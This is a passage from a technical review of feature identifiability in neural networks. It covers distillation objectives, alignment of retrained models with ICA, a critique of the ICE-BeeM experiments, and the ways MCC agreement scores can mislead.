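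A better proof would not help much, because the paper shows that the factor 1/τ is unavoidable and that only the logarithmic part could be improved. If one of 100 labels goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.002 at the expense of a likely label, the KL divergence is about 0.0003 and d² is about 0.48, more than 1,500 times as large.

### Distilling a teacher's features

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, usually by minimising the KL divergence between their output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues compared this method with two that match the networks' scores, one by minimising the squared differences and the other by minimising the absolute differences. They used an artificial dataset with seven labels, CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and SUB (generated bird images in 33 classes). The networks had 2, 50 and 10 features,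 respectively, so each dataset had enough labels. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

| Data | What the student minimises | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| | Absolute score differences | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| | Squared score differences | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
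| | Absolute score differences | 49.2% | 0.77 |
| | Squared score differences | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| | Absolute score differences | 92% | 0.99 |
| | Squared score differences | 92% | 0.99 |

The training method hardly affects a student's label accuracy, but it does affect how similar the student is to its teacher. The bird images show why this matters for interpreting features. Each image has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour, and the teachers had learned to represent the attributes as well as the classes. A linear classifier could predict the attribute from a teacher's features with 92% accuracy. With features from students trained on the KL divergence, its accuracy was 6%, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. With features from students trained on the scores, it was 75% for absolute differences and 72% for squared ones.

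This is consistent with another theorem in the paper. If a linear probe recovers some property from the teacher's features, the error of the best probe on the student's features is at most a constant times d². The constant depends on how the probe's weights relate to the teacher's label vectors.

The experiments do not test the theory cleanly, though. On the artificial data and the bird images, the students trained on scores also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. So some of the difference between the two groups may come from easier optimisation rather than from the limits of what a given KL divergence guarantees. A cleaner comparison would use students with equal KL divergences and different logit distances.

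If a teacher's scores for unlikely labels are mostly noise, a student trained to match every score learns that noise. Nielsen and colleagues had not tried the method on language models, which have far more unlikely labels.

### Agreement between retrained models

Nelson and colleagues call features ε-nearly identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two parameter settings that minimise the expected loss (the average loss over unlimited data), some map in the class brings the features within ε of each other for almost every input. This definition allows small differences between the features, but both networks must still minimise this loss exactly, so it does not cover networks whose distributions are only nearly equal.

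Their theorem on earlier layers, described above for softmax models, shows that the features are nearly identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts if the rest of the network hardly distorts small distances. They also prove that ICA can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. Making the features uncorrelated, each with variance 1, reduces any linear mixing to a rotation or reflection, and ICA then determines the axes. If the features were identifiable up to a linear map with error ε, the result is identifiable up to order and sign with error Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on how unevenly the features vary and on how sharply the ICA criterion separates its best solution from the others.

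An experiment tested the role of distortion with pairs of small autoencoders, which compress an image into a few features and reconstruct it. The decoders had three layers with orthogonal weight matrices and LeakyReLU activations with slope α for negative inputs. Such a decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1/α³, which is 8 for α = 0.5 and about 1.4 for α = 0.9. As the theorem predicts, the features of separately trained autoencoders agreed more closely when the measured distortion was smaller.

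They then compared larger models that others had trained. The table gives the average distance between two models' features after the best alignment of each kind, as a fraction of the diameter of the feature space. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and a masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of its input.

| Models compared | Reordering only | Rotation and scale | Any linear map | ICA, then reordering |
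|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Although the ICA step is applied to each model separately, it closes 59% of the gap between reordering and the best rotation for the masked autoencoder, 40% for ResNet-18 and 25% for Pythia.

The linear alignment of the language models has an average error of 13% of the diameter, nearly four times that of the masked autoencoder, though Nelson and colleagues describe it as excellent. Under the exact theorem, the error would be zero for two language models with the same distribution and diverse label vectors. For the masked autoencoder, a general linear map fits three times as well as a rotation, so the two runs evidently differ by considerable stretching, which the theorem on earlier layers allows only as part of its error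 term.

Under stronger assumptions, the features shared across runs match the true latents. Nelson and colleagues prove this, up to a small error, when the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly, and the map from latents to data also nearly preserves distances. On four image collections with known factors, applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder's features raised the average modularity score, which measures whether each feature encodes only one factor, from 0.39 to 0.65.

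### The ICE-BeeM image experiments

In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues made an early comparison of retrained networks on real images. They trained their conditional energy-based model from 20 random starts on each of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The conditioning variable y was the image's class. As a baseline, they trained energy-based models without a conditioning variable.

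They compared the runs by MCC directly, to test whether the features matched up to permutation and scaling. They also computed MCC after fitting a linear map between the two sets of features with CCA, to test for affine equivalence. They chose the map and the matching on half of the test images and computed the scores on the other half. By both measures, the conditional model's features were more consistent between runs than the baseline's.

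The networks were far outside the theorems' conditions, although Khemakhem and colleagues concluded that the results validated the theorems. Each network had as many features as input values (784 for MNIST and 3,072 for the photographs), but the diversity condition allows at most 9 features for 10 classes and 99 for 100. The MNIST model paired its features with their squares, which would have required 1,569 different values of y. Khemakhem and colleagues also had not proved that the architecture, a variant of the U-Net with many skip connections, meets the other conditions.

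The theorems therefore predict nothing about most of these features, so something else must explain the observed agreement. For example, convolutions and skip connections may tie a feature to a place in the image, so that different runs put similar information in the same position. The baseline helps separate the effect of conditioning from such effects. It shows that conditioning on the class makes training more reproducible, but not that the proof explains why.

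Low agreement would not have refuted the theorems either, because the runs could have learned different distributions. A real test would have to measure the distance between the distributions as well as between the features, and compare networks that satisfy the diversity condition with similar ones that violate it.

Khemakhem and colleagues also credited identifiability for better classification. They trained on eight classes, then used logistic regression on the features to distinguish the other two. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the conditional model reached 77.1% accuracy and the baseline 56.3% when both used a convolutional network with 50 features. With the U-Net, the baseline was slightly more accurate, at 99.9% against 99.7% on FashionMNIST and 98.4% against 97.8% on MNIST. Identifiability is not a reason to expect better classification here, since features can be the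 same in every run without being useful for a new task.

### How scores of agreement mislead

Even a high MCC may not mean that individual features match. *Who Guards the Guardians?* analyses this with artificial features whose relation to the true latents is known. Suppose there are three latents with variance 1. The first is uncorrelated with the others, and z₂ and z₃ have correlation r. A network recovers z₁ perfectly but mixes the other two, so that its features are z₁, z₂ + 0.5z₃ and 0.5z₂ + z₃. The correlation between z₂ and the feature matched with it is

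(1 + 0.5r) / √(1.25 + r),

and it is the same for z₃. The MCC is the average of this value, counted twice, and 1 for the first latent.

A worse network might have z₂ + z₃ as both its second and its third feature, so that nobody could recover z₂ and z₃ separately. The correlation of this sum with each of z₂ and z₃ is √((1 + r)/2).

| Correlation r of z₂ and z₃ | MCC, mixed features | MCC, duplicate features |
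|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The networks compute the same functions of the latents in every row, and only the data change. As z₂ and z₃ become more alike, any mixture of them correlates strongly with both, so the MCC can be 0.98 even when a whole dimension has been lost.

Linear regression (R²) tests only for affine equivalence, so it correctly gives the mixed features a score of 1 at every correlation. But it does not reliably detect the lost dimension, because the duplicate features' score rises from 0.67 at r = 0 to 0.97 at r = 0.9.

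MCC can also be high when latents are missing, since it averages only over matched pairs. A network with a single feature that equals one of 10 latents has an MCC of 1. Its average R² across the 10 latents would be 0.1 if the latents were independent.

Small samples cause a further error. With N samples, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 1/√N in size, and matching picks out the largest correlations. For m random features, *Who Guards the Guardians?* derives a chance score of roughly √(2 log m/N). It reports a measured MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many features as samples, and advises against trusting MCC when there are more than a tenth as many.

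That rule is too simple, because the formula depends much more on the number of samples than on the ratio. The paper's calculated values correspond to 10 features, so its ratio of one half means 20 samples, for which the formula gives 0.48. (The measured 0.83 is puzzlingly high, because the best of 10 chance correlations averages about 0.4 with 20 samples.) With 4,096 features and 400 samples, the ratio is 20 times as large, but the formula gives 0.20.

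In the ICE-BeeM photograph experiments, with 3,072 features and 5,000 scored images, chance would add about 0.06 at most to the MCC. Choosing the matching on separate images removes nearly all of this increase. Correlated features are a more serious concern, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and features tied to neighbouring positions may be too. Scoring random features of the same size, as the paper recommends, measures how much of an MCC is due to chance, but it would not detect inflation from correlated features.
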